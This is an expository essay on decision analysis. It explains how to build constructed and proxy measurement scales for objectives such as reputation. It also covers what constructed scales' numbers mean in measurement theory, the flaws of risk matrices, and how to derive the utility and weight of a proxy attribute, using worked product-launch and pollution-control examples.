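# Constructing Measurement Scales for Objectives That Have No Natural Measure

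## Objectives, attributes and the three kinds of measure

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing among options when several aims matter and the outcomes are uncertain. Analysts have applied it to the siting of airports and power plants, to medical treatment and to company strategy. They first ask the decision maker what he or she wants from the choice. They then find a measure for each aim, forecast how every option would perform on it, and combine the forecasts into a ranking. Unlike money or travel time, aims such as privacy, trust or reputation have no ready-made unit, so the analyst has to build a scale or settle for something countable that tends to vary with the aim.

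*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) mentions a manager who is bringing out a new product and wants profit, a larger market share and a better reputation for quality. Suppose she must choose between launching now and spending six more months on testing. She has to decide whether the company's reputation is worth the six months. Her accountants can state the cost of the testing in dollars, which anyone can understand, but they have no comparable measure for reputation. *Addressing Reputation's Reputation in Management Research* (Parker, Gong and Mui, 2022) calls good measures of reputation hard to find, and *Current challenges facing the measurement of corporate reputation* reports that neither researchers nor practitioners share a single criterion for defining or measuring it.

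### The basic terms

An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve through the decision. A fundamental objective is wanted for its own sake in that decision, while a means objective is wanted only because it helps to achieve something else. Bond and colleagues illustrate the difference with education. For someone who studies purely to earn more, "increase my knowledge" is a means to "increase my salary", but for someone who enjoys knowing the subject, knowledge is fundamental. So the manager has to decide whether reputation is a means or a fundamental objective for her before anyone builds a scale for it. If a good name matters only because it leads to later sales, and the profit forecast already includes those sales, a separate score for reputation counts the same money twice. Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*,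 therefore require that a set of objectives contain no redundancy.

An objective that nobody lists gets no measure, and people are poor at listing their objectives. Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to write down what was relevant to choosing a business school, and then showed them a master list of 28 candidate objectives. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. Ticking a box takes little effort, so this count may overstate how much they had left out. But the students also ranked their ten most important objectives, and 71 per cent had left at least one of their top five off their original list.

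An attribute measures how far an option achieves an objective. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives the example of profit in 1975, measured in thousands of dollars, on which an option might reach the level 188. Terminology varies. Gregory, Failing and colleagues, in *Structured Decision Making*, write "performance measure". Franco and Montibeller use "criterion" as a synonym for attribute, whereas other writers use it for the objective itself.

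An influence diagram uses arrows to show which factors affect which, from the options to the objectives. For the launch, an arrow would run from months of testing to number of defects. Two more would run from number of defects, one to customer complaints and the other to what customers think of the company.

A value function turns the levels of an attribute into numbers that express preference when outcomes are certain, commonly from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Richards (2009), in *Creating Multi Objective Value Functions from Non-Independent Values*, draws two value functions for the distance to a lunch place. For one diner, value falls at a constant rate as distance increases, while for the other it stays the same up to five miles and then falls sharply.

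A utility function also covers uncertain outcomes. For each option, the analyst multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. The option with the highest expected utility ranks first. An outcome's utility can differ from its value. The manager may feel that a middling reputation is halfway between a bad one and an excellent one, which gives it a value of 0.5, and still prefer it to a coin toss between the two extremes. Her utility for the middling reputation is then above 0.5, say 0.6.

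To combine several attributes the analyst needs weights. A weight is the scaling constant that fixes how much moving one attribute from its worst to its best level counts against the same move on the others. In the additive form, the simpler of the two that Keeney sets out, the utility of a consequence with levels x₁ to xₙ is

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

where each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights kᵢ sum to 1. Suppose that profit from the launch can lie anywhere between nothing and 10 million dollars, that its utility rises in a straight line, and that the manager gives profit a weight of 0.6 and reputation 0.4. Launching now brings 8 million dollars and an even chance of a middling or a bad reputation, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.60. Testing first brings 5 million and an excellent reputation: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. She should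 test. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the two totals change places and she should launch. The weights also imply a price. At 0.6 and 0.4, going from the worst reputation to the best is worth two thirds of the profit range, about 6.7 million dollars.

Simple addition presupposes that the attributes do not interact. Keeney's condition for two attributes is that the manager's preferences among gambles on profit stay the same whatever the reputation, and her preferences among gambles on reputation stay the same whatever the profit. Her utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the multiplicative form for two attributes comes to

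u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If the two constants sum to less than 1, the last term is positive, and a good name adds more when profits are also high. If they sum to more than 1, high profits partly make up for a bad name, and a good name partly makes up for low profits.

### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Scoring options on several attributes is an older idea than classifying the attributes by type. Raiffa's *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969) represented each option by a sequence of numbers, one for its performance on each attribute. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) discussed the problem that arises when a number measures the decision maker's objective only indirectly, and *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) started from its argument. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking*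 (1992) has a chapter on the types of attribute, with separate sections on developing constructed attributes and using proxies.

A natural attribute is a measure in general use that directly counts or gauges the objective. A constructed attribute is a scale made for the decision, whose levels are written descriptions of outcomes. A proxy attribute is a measurable quantity linked to the objective, but it does not itself describe how well the objective is achieved.

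Franco and Montibeller's main example, the choice of a site for an industrial plant in Brazil, contains all three kinds of measure. Logistic costs have a natural attribute, US dollars. The scale for the availability of skilled labour is a set of labels, which run from a region full of skilled workers from similar plants down to a site where "the plant will need to provide training to all its new employees". The attribute for obtaining planning permission is the number of months that the application takes to process. This is a proxy, and it may be unreliable, because the client wants the permission and a planning office can refuse quickly.

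The manager in the launch decision could measure reputation in three ways. She could count complaints per thousand units sold in the first year. This is a proxy, because complaints and reputation are separate consequences of defects in the influence diagram. She could have someone write a constructed attribute, with a top level such as "trade reviewers and most customers recommend the product to others" and a bottom level such as "reviewers warn against the product and large retailers stop stocking it". Or she could use the company's place in *Fortune* magazine's reputation rankings, which are based on the opinions of people in business. The ranking is a fairly direct measure, constructed by somebody else, if she wants the esteem of those people, but it is a proxy if she cares about her customers' opinions.

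The *Fortune* case does not sit comfortably in any one of the three boxes, and there are many like it. Kirkwood's textbook *Strategic Decision Making* (1997) therefore sorts attributes twice over, as natural or constructed and as direct or proxy. Franco and Montibeller use the same crossing, which gives four combinations:

| | Direct | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Logistic costs in US dollars | Months of processing, for the objective of obtaining permission |
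| Constructed | Described levels of skilled-labour availability | An index of complaints, returned goods and hostile press reports, for reputation |

Their wording does not quite fit their own scheme. They define both natural and constructed attributes as measuring the objective directly, which would leave the right-hand column empty, even though a month is plainly a natural unit. The crossing makes sense if "natural" refers only to the unit. In the threefold division, everything in the right-hand column is a proxy.

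Whether a quantity is a proxy depends on the objective. Months of processing are a direct measure for a client whose objective is to open the plant early. A constructed scale can also be indirect. An analyst who averages complaints, returns and press reports into an index from 0 to 100 has constructed a scale, but a score of 70 on it does not describe anyone's opinion of the company. Published rankings carry a similar risk. Bermiss, Zajac and King discuss the view that financial performance drives the *Fortune* rankings. To the extent that it does, a manager who scores both profit and the ranking counts profit twice.

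### Five properties of a good attribute

In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) complain that analysts usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. They say an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Franco and Montibeller apply the same five criteria to attributes of every kind.

An unambiguous attribute has a clear relationship between what happens and the level that describes it. A reputation scale with the levels "good", "fair" and "poor" is ambiguous because two managers could rate the same product recall differently, one as "fair" and the other as "poor". Franco and Montibeller observe that quantitative attributes tend to be less ambiguous than qualitative ones. This is true of dollars, but a "3 out of 5" with no further definition is as vague as the word "fair".

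A scale is comprehensive if its levels cover the full range of consequences that the options could have. If the worst level on the manager's scale is "some customers complain in public", but launching now could lead to injuries and a lawsuit, the scale leaves out the outcome she fears most. This omission also affects the weights, because a weight depends on the distance between the worst level and the best. In the launch example, doubling the profit range from 10 to 20 million dollars would require changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25 to represent the same preferences. An analyst who changes a range but keeps the old weights changes the decision maker's trade-offs without asking her.

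The levels of a measure should describe the consequences of carrying out an option as directly as possible. Proxies are indirect by definition. For example, a count of complaints leaves out customers who don't complain but buy from someone else next time.

An attribute is operational if people can in practice obtain the information it requires and use the attribute to make trade-offs. "The share of households that will trust the brand in ten years" is direct and clear enough, but nobody in the company could forecast it for either launch date. Excess precision causes a milder form of this problem. Richards remarks that measuring the distance to lunch in millimetres is probably useless, since the data are far less accurate than that.

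Richards also gives a good example of a measure that is hard to understand, the distance to a restaurant as a fraction of the drive to one's own house, which means nothing to anyone who does not know where one lives. Franco and Montibeller regard understandability as critical when a group makes the decision, because the members must follow the consequences and trade-offs themselves and then explain them to people outside the group.

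Choosing a measure involves trade-offs between these properties. Complaints per thousand units are unambiguous, operational and easy to understand, and fail badly only on directness. A described scale of customer opinion is more direct but takes more effort to forecast. A busy committee might well choose complaints for this reason, even without a psychological bias towards proxies.

### Choosing among the kinds

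Keeney and Gregory present a decision model for choosing among natural, constructed and proxy attributes. Franco and Montibeller refer readers to that model and give an order of preference. They recommend a direct attribute over a proxy wherever possible. If the objective as a whole has no direct attribute, they recommend trying to split it into parts that do, without splitting it too far. Among direct attributes, they consider a natural one typically better than a constructed one, provided that the natural one exists and gives the decision makers a clear way to assess the options.

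In the launch example, reputation has no natural attribute. Under the rule, the manager can divide it into reputation among customers for reliability and reputation among retailers for honouring warranties, each of which is easier to describe than the whole. She should probably stop there, because every further part needs its own scale, forecasts and weight. Neither part has a natural unit, so she has levels written for both. She uses a proxy such as complaints only if she lacks the time or the people to write and forecast those levels.

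The preference for natural attributes is only a presumption. It exists because everybody already understands the unit, but a familiar unit can still leave out part of what the decision maker cares about. For example, profit in dollars is a direct measure for a company that wants money, but it does not show whether the money arrives this year or in ten years. If the timing matters, the manager needs a better definition of the attribute.

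An attribute of any kind should describe consequences and give the analyst a basis for trade-offs. The description is adequate if someone who reads only the level can picture what would happen under the option. For the trade-offs, the analyst can ask the manager how much profit she would give up to reduce complaints from 40 per thousand units to 20. To answer, she has to guess how those complaints affect the company's reputation, and her guess becomes part of the weight, where nobody can inspect it. If the analyst instead asks what she would pay to move from "reviewers warn against the product" to "reviewers are divided", she knows what she would get for the money. Her answer applies only to that step. She cannot assume from it that the next step up is worth the same, because the numbers attached to the levels may show only their order.

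## Measurement theory on what a constructed scale's numbers mean

An analyst who describes five levels of reputation will usually number them 0 to 4, but averaging those numbers as if they were dollars may produce a meaningless result. In measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent things that are not numbers, the test is whether the conclusion would still hold if the analyst had numbered the levels in a different but equally correct way.

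### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, classify scales by their admissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to the numbers and still have a correct measurement. Converting grams to pounds multiplies every mass by the same positive constant, and the choice of unit is arbitrary, so mass is on a ratio scale. Fahrenheit and Celsius differ in their zero points as well as their units, so temperature is on an interval scale. Mohs's hardness scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Any renumbering that keeps the order would be equally correct, so the scale is ordinal.

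| Scale | Admissible transformation | Example | Comparisons that survive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Mohs hardness | Which of two is higher |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in °F or °C | Also ratios of differences, and which of two averages is higher |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Mass | Also ratios of the numbers themselves |

In their definition, a numerical statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. If one day reaches 100°F and the next reaches 110°F, the ratio of the second to the first is 1.10. In Celsius the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees and the ratio is 1.15, so "ten per cent hotter" is not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences are meaningful because they are the same in both units. If three successive days reach 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the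 second in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

### Why the level numbers cannot be averaged

Suppose the manager's analyst describes five levels of harm that a launch could do to the company's reputation, and later elicits the manager's utilities for them.

| Level | Description | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No customer complains in public | 100 |
| 1 | A few customers complain in public | 90 |
| 2 | Reviewers are divided | 70 |
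| 3 | Reviewers warn against the product | 20 |
| 4 | Reviewers warn against it and large retailers stop stocking it | 0 |

The engineers have found a fault. Under option A, the company sells the product as it is and discloses the fault, which is certain to result in level 2. Under option B, it ships an untested repair, which is equally likely to result in level 0 or level 3. The expected utility is 70 for A and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 for B, so she should choose A. Averaging the levels would favor B instead, because low numbers are good and the average is 2 for A and 1.5 for B.

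The level numbers give the wrong answer because they only rank the levels. The analyst could have numbered the same descriptions 0, 1, 3, 8 and 10, which would make the averages 3 for A and 4 for B. A would then look better, even though neither the outcomes nor anyone's opinion of them had changed. Utilities do not have this problem, because multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding any constant leaves A ahead.

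Anyone who averages the numbers 0 to 4 treats the steps between them as equal, with utilities of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. With those utilities, B would win by 62.5 to 50. The manager's own steps are 10, 20, 50 and 20, and the step of 50 is where reviewers turn against the product. The analyst has to ask her for these step sizes because the level descriptions don't give them.

Sometimes the order of the levels is enough to choose between options. If one option led to level 1 for certain and another to level 2 or 3, the first would be better under any numbering that preserved the order, so the analyst could reject the second without utilities.

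### Giving the levels interval values

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes bisection, a procedure taken from Kirkwood's textbook. The decision maker names an outcome for which moving up to it from the worst outcome is as large an improvement as moving from it to the best. This outcome gets the value 0.5. The midpoints of the two halves, found the same way, get 0.25 and 0.75, and the analyst continues until there are enough points to draw the curve.

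This works well for dollars, but a scale with five descriptions may have no level at the midpoint. The analyst can instead ask her to compare steps. If going from level 4 to level 2 is a bigger improvement than going from level 2 to level 0, level 2 is worth more than half the range. The analyst can also ask her to rate the levels directly. Smith and Dyer borrow the example of a young doctor who rates cities to work in, with San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. These ratings do more than rank the cities. They also imply that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

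MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique) needs only qualitative judgements about differences of value, according to Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick (2004) in *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH*. The decision maker compares two levels at a time and calls the difference weak, moderate, strong and so on, without giving numbers. Bana e Costa and Chagas (2002), in *A career choice problem*, describe a procedure that checks whether her answers are consistent as she gives them. A chain of four linear programs then converts the words into numbers and shows where her answers may be incoherent. Bana e Costa and Vansnick want the participants to discuss any incoherence.

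Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, set out the conditions that a constructed scale's numbers must satisfy. On every attribute, a completely unacceptable level is assigned 0 and a perfectly satisfactory level is assigned 1, after which only ratios of differences are meaningful. These ratios must also multiply consistently. If the difference between levels 3 and 2 is 2.5 times the difference between levels 2 and 1, which is twice the difference between levels 1 and 0, then the difference between levels 3 and 2 must be five times the difference between levels 1 and 0.

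Different sets of numbers can fit the same verbal judgements. Suppose the manager calls the step between levels 0 and 1 weak, the steps between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 moderate, and the step between 2 and 3 strong. Values of 100, 90, 70, 20 and 0 fit those answers, but so do 100, 85, 60, 25 and 0. If the analyst used the second set as utilities, B would beat A by 62.5 to 60. The analyst must also ask the manager whether falling from level 2 to level 3 is worse than falling from level 0 to level 2. A is the better option exactly when the fall from 2 to 3 is worse, as it is on the first set (50 against 30) but not on the second (35 against 40).

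Bisection and MACBETH produce values under certainty, but the outcome of the repair is uncertain. Lotteries yield utilities directly. To value level 2, the analyst offers the manager a choice between level 2 for certain and a lottery that gives level 0 with probability p and level 4 otherwise. He varies p until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at p = 0.7, her utility for level 2 is 70. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace the approach to the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947, and report that the large literature on expected utility has led almost without exception to interval scales.

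The analyst can also use lotteries to check whether her answers are consistent. With the utilities in the table, she should be indifferent between level 2 for certain and the untested repair when the repair has a 62.5 per cent chance of working, since 0.625 × 100 + 0.375 × 20 = 70. If she names 50 per cent instead, no single utility function fits all her answers, and the analyst has to go back over them with her.

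Some economists and decision theorists accept only lotteries, not judgements about the strength of a preference. Smith and Dyer report that these critics call such judgements "nonoperational" because they correspond to no choice anyone could make, even hypothetically. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare two improvements, he would ask what the question meant. In Dyer's experience, most people are quite willing to answer it. Their answers may still be unstable, which is a reason to ask about the same step in more than one way.

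### Adding values across attributes

When outcomes are certain and there are three or more attributes, a correct function that adds weighted values exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. This condition involves no gambles and requires only that the trade-offs within any group of attributes not depend on the levels of the others. The manager's trade-off between profit and delay, for example, must be the same whether the product's reputation is good or bad.

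The condition concerns only which options she prefers, so all it guarantees is a sum that puts the options in the right order. A difference of 0.2 in the total need not stand for the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979) gives conditions for a stronger kind of function, whose differences do represent the strength of her preferences. Smith and Dyer list three that together are sufficient for the additive form:

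- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent.
- Preferences and improvements agree. If she prefers x to y, then moving up to x from some worse outcome z is a bigger improvement than moving up to y from z. Dyer and Sarin call this difference consistency.
- For at least one attribute, an improvement counts for the same amount whatever the levels of the others. They call this difference independence.

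Smith and Dyer work through a case in which the last condition fails. A person cares about her state of health q, which can run from 0.2 to 1, the years l that she will live in that state, up to 50, and her annual consumption c. Her true value function is q × √l × u(c), where u is some increasing function. Her trade-offs satisfy preferential independence, so an additive function exists. It is the logarithm of the product:

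ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c).

The analyst asks her for the midpoint in health between 0.2 and 1. With her lifespan held fixed, value rises linearly with q, so she answers 0.6. He does the same for years and consumption and adds the three curves. The result can rank her options wrongly, because the correct midpoint for the additive function is about 0.447. To find it by questioning, he would have to find the health level for which she would give up as many years to rise from 0.2 to that level as to rise from there to 1. Here she would give up 40 of her 50 years for each improvement. Smith and Dyer say that almost no one does this in practice, because the question is so hard.

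The shortcut fails because better health is worth more to her over a long life than over a short one. When preferential independence holds but difference independence does not, a weaker condition can sometimes justify a multiplicative function. It requires only that improvements on one attribute keep the same order, rather than the same size, at all levels of the other attributes.

In a 1998 study, Parnell and colleagues scored 43 concepts for US Air Force systems on 134 attributes. They had the project teams agree on whether each value function was linear, concave, convex or S-shaped. Smith and Dyer object that such shapes have no meaning without a measurable value function. In the health example, the product is linear in q and the equivalent sum is logarithmic, yet both give the same ranking.

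Measuring value in money avoids judgments of strength of preference, but adding the amounts still requires difference independence, and also requires that value be linear in money. If the doctor is indifferent between 100,000 dollars a year in Los Angeles and 120,000 in Ann Arbor, living in Los Angeles is worth 20,000 dollars a year to her. That amount can be added to others only if it stays the same at every salary. A doctor who would pay more to live in San Francisco when she earns more does not meet this condition.

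So before adding, the analyst has to ask the manager whether her trade-offs between two attributes depend on a third, and whether the improvement from "reviewers warn against the product" to "reviewers are divided" is worth as much to her when profits are low as when they are high.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine ordinal ratings without asking any such questions. A risk matrix, for example, is a table with probability ratings along one side and severity ratings along the other. Each cell assigns a priority, commonly green, yellow or red. Under some guidance, users also multiply the ratings. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which the products imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

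Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared risk matrices with the quantity they are meant to measure, probability times severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10 per cent. Very different risks can get the same rating, which he calls range compression, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which US Military Standard 882C ranks two hazards in the wrong order.

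The errors arise because risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a lower probability can offset a higher severity, and the horizontal and vertical borders of the cells cannot follow that curve. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what Cox deduces from three modest conditions. Every risk in a red cell should exceed every risk in a green one. Raising probability and severity together should not take a risk from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three conditions, with green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner and yellow elsewhere.

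Even that matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and each is divided into thirds, a risk with probability 0.3 and severity 1 has size 0.30 and falls in a green cell. A risk with probability 0.4 and severity 0.4 has size 0.16 but falls in a yellow cell.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when probability and severity are negatively correlated. Suppose the two always add up to 0.8, and a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5. Risks below 0.5 on both scales rate "low", and those above 0.5 on one scale rate "medium". Every low risk then has a size (probability times severity) between 0.15 and 0.16, and every medium risk is smaller than 0.15. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk backwards, whereas random guessing would rank about half of them correctly. A mild negative correlation need not do this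 much harm, because the correlation has to be strong enough for the risks to lie roughly along the curves of equal risk. But Eight to Late describes negative correlations as quite common, because many projects have both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

Talbot, a practitioner, replies that such analyses consider a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people use with it, and that two-by-two matrices are rare in practice. Better level descriptions would certainly help people assign ratings, but they would not fix the error in the three-by-three example, where both risks have exact numbers and the colouring is the best available. Organisations also don't reliably use the best colouring. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found inconsistent colouring in most of them, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

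A matrix might still be useful for communicating risk, although *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found in two online experiments with 2,699 participants that matrices were not always better than plain text. An analyst who has the time can rank risks without the matrix's colours by estimating each probability as a number, valuing the severity levels with lotteries and multiplying the two.

### Michell's objection

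All of this assumes that the interval numbers measure a quantitative attribute. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, accuses psychologists of devising instruments without first testing that assumption. In his account, an attribute is quantitative if its magnitudes have an additive structure, so that one can be a certain multiple of another. Lengths have this structure, and anyone can test part of it by laying two straight rods end to end against a third. The evidence for density and temperature is indirect. The claim that intelligence or an attitude has this structure is an empirical hypothesis that may be false, and Michell holds that scientists have to test it before they devise instruments.

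Michell blames the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Michell found 44 books in a university's psychology library that defined measurement, and 39 of them used a formula of this type. None came close to the definition used in the physical sciences, which is the estimation of the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. By Stevens's definition, writing 0 to 4 beside five descriptions of reputation counts as measurement because it follows a rule. Narens and Luce recount that Stevens was responding to a British scientific commission, a majority of which declared in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible because psychologists had no operation like laying rods end to end. Stevens answered that a scale's admissible transformations matter, not the existence of such an operation. But Narens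 and Luce also fault him for relying on intuition to establish that his own method of rating loudness gave a ratio scale.

A decision analyst can reply that, with a constructed attribute, the manager's utilities represent only her preferences among five outcomes that she can read about, not a hidden quantity of reputation inside the company. A utility of 70 for level 2 means that she is indifferent between level 2 and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of level 0 and a 30 per cent chance of level 4. Suppes and Zinnes support this view by replacing the question whether two intervals are "really" equal with the question whether all admissible numberings are linear transformations of one another. Michell himself exempts Luce, Suppes and their associates from his charge of ignoring the structure of attributes.

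The reply is sound, but the analyst still has to test the hypothesis that her preferences are orderly enough for interval numbers to represent them. Narens and Luce acknowledge that people sometimes violate the classical theory of expected utility. The check with the 62.5 per cent chance is a small test, for one person and one scale, of whether her preferences are orderly enough, and an analyst who skips it does what Michell complains of. A researcher who adds up questionnaire answers and calls the total a person's trust cannot give this reply, because the researcher is claiming to measure something in the respondent. Getting much the same total on a second occasion shows that the total is reliable, but not that trust is a quantity.

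## Utility theory on what a proxy is worth

A manager who puts a value on fewer complaints is also guessing how fewer complaints would affect the company's reputation. Keeney and Raiffa argued that such judgements require complex inferences, which people may not be able to make consistently, and that this may bias the utilities. The analyst can spare her the inference by asking her only about reputation and then calculating the utility of complaints.

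### Deriving the utility of a proxy level

Fischer and colleagues used an example from pollution control. The fundamental attributes were the cost of the controls and the illness that pollution causes, and the proxy for illness was emissions. Suppose a city council must decide how strictly to control a smelter's emissions. It has agreed on descriptions of three levels of illness and a utility for each. Epidemiologists have supplied a link model, here a table showing how likely each level of illness is at the lowest and highest emissions under consideration.

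| Illness | Utility | Probability at lowest emissions | Probability at highest emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A moderate number | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Many cases | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The utility of an emissions level y is the expected utility of the illness x that goes with it:

v(y) = E[u(x) | y] = Σₓ p(x | y) u(x).

For the lowest emissions this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. For the highest it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.35.

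An analyst who uses v ranks the options exactly as if he had forecast illness directly. The expected utility of illness under option a is the sum of p(x | a)u(x) over the levels of illness, and he can split each probability according to the emissions that the option might produce:

Σₓ p(x | a) u(x) = Σ_y p(y | a) Σₓ p(x | y) u(x) = Σ_y p(y | a) v(y).

The split assumes that a given level of emissions implies the same illness whichever option produced it. This is sometimes false.

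To value a proxy level, the analyst must average the utilities of the possible outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) compares an option that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all or none of them. The expected loss is the same, but most people would prefer to lose half for certain. Suppose losing half has a utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 for losing all the fish to 1 for losing none. Then a proxy level that always corresponds to losing half is worth 0.7, and one that corresponds to an equal chance of losing all or none is worth 0.5. An expert's single best guess of the loss at each proxy level would hide this difference.

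### Separating facts from values

In the formula, the probabilities p(x | y) are a factual judgement about how emissions affect people in the valley, and the utilities u(x) are a value judgement about how bad the illness would be. Keeney makes the same distinction between an impact model, which predicts the consequences of each option, and a preference model, which represents how desirable those consequences are.

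Different people can then check the probabilities and the utilities. Epidemiologists can compare the probabilities with hospital records from similar towns, and their forecasts can turn out wrong. An analyst can use lotteries to test whether the council's utilities are consistent, and voters can object to them, but no record can show that they are wrong.

If people state only a weight for the proxy, nobody can tell the two judgements behind it apart. Suppose two councillors seem to agree because each puts 37.5 per cent of the weight on emissions and the rest on cost. The first gives illness a weight of 0.6 and thinks that cutting emissions from the highest level to the lowest raises the expected utility of illness by 0.4. The second gives illness a weight of 0.4 and thinks the same cut raises its expected utility by 0.9. If a study convinced both that the increase was 0.4, the second councillor's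 weight on emissions would have to fall to about 21 per cent, while the first councillor's would not change.

Keeney reports a study of nuclear plants on the New England coast in which J. G. Gros assessed utilities directly over proxies. Gros asked people who knew the interests of environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local groups to value four things: monetary costs, the population within fifteen miles, the temperature of the released cooling water, and site capacity. If the environmentalists and the utility companies valued water temperature differently, the utility functions alone could not show whether the two groups disagreed about the worth of fish or about what warm water does to fish.

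The separation is never complete, because the choice of x contains a value judgement. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* illustrates this with the objective of minimising loss of life. Counting deaths weights every death equally, while counting years of life lost gives more weight to the deaths of children. The council has the same problem with "cases", since a cough and a stroke are one case each, and an epidemiologist cannot decide for the council whether they should count equally.

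### The weight that a proxy inherits

Suppose the council gives illness a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4. The controls can cost anywhere from nothing to 100 million dollars, and utility falls in a straight line as cost rises. If c is the utility of the cost, an option with emissions y has an expected utility of

0.6 v(y) + 0.4 c.

The function v runs from 0.35 to 0.75, whereas an attribute's utility normally runs from 0 to 1. The analyst therefore defines a rescaled function w(y) that is 0 at the highest emissions and 1 at the lowest, so that v(y) = 0.35 + 0.40 w(y). Substituting gives

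0.21 + 0.24 w(y) + 0.40 c.

The constant 0.21 is the same for every option and cannot affect the ranking. The weight on emissions is 0.24, which is the weight on illness multiplied by the difference that emissions make to its expected utility. In general,

k_proxy = k_fundamental × [v(best y) − v(worst y)].

All utilities on the illness scale lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in brackets cannot exceed 1 and the proxy's weight cannot exceed the weight of its objective. The two weights are equal only if the lowest emissions guarantee few cases and the highest guarantee many. If emissions did not help predict illness, the difference and the proxy's weight would both be 0.

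The weights 0.24 and 0.40 add up to 0.64. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so an analyst may rescale them to sum to 1, as *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) does in a case study of an invasive species. Emissions then get 0.24 / 0.64, or 37.5 per cent, and cost gets 62.5 per cent. Cost has a larger share than before only because choosing an emissions level controls less of what the council cares about than choosing an illness level would, not because the council cares more about money.

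A councillor who thinks that illness deserves 60 per cent of the weight, and that emissions stand for illness, will mistakenly put 60 per cent on emissions. With the correct weights, which follow from the council's own values and the epidemiologists' probabilities, going from the highest emissions to the lowest is worth 0.24 / 0.40 of the cost range, or 60 million dollars. With weights of 60 and 40, it would be worth 150 million, which is more than any of the controls cost. Suppose that tight controls cost 80 million dollars and achieve the lowest emissions, while loose controls cost 10 million and leave emissions at their highest. With the correct weights, the loose controls score higher, by 0.57 to 0.53, because the tight ones cost 70 million more for a benefit worth 60 million. With 60 per cent on emissions, the tight controls would score higher, by 0.68 to 0.36. Nearly all of Fischer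 and colleagues' subjects gave the proxy too much weight in this way.

The ceiling applies to a proxy that stands for a single objective. If emissions also cause haze, and the council wants clear air for its own sake, the weight on emissions is the sum of each objective's weight times its difference in expected utility. If illness and clear air each have a weight of 0.3 and a difference of 0.8, emissions get a weight of 0.48, which is more than either objective's weight but less than their combined weight of 0.6.

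The result also depends on the additive form. In the multiplicative form, the extra term contains the product of the two utilities, and the expectation of a product is not generally the product of the expectations. The analyst can still use v(y) if the cost of each option is certain, or if knowing the cost would not change the forecast of illness at a given level of emissions. But if a long, cold winter both raises the cost of running the filters and makes more people ill, he needs the joint probabilities of cost and illness.

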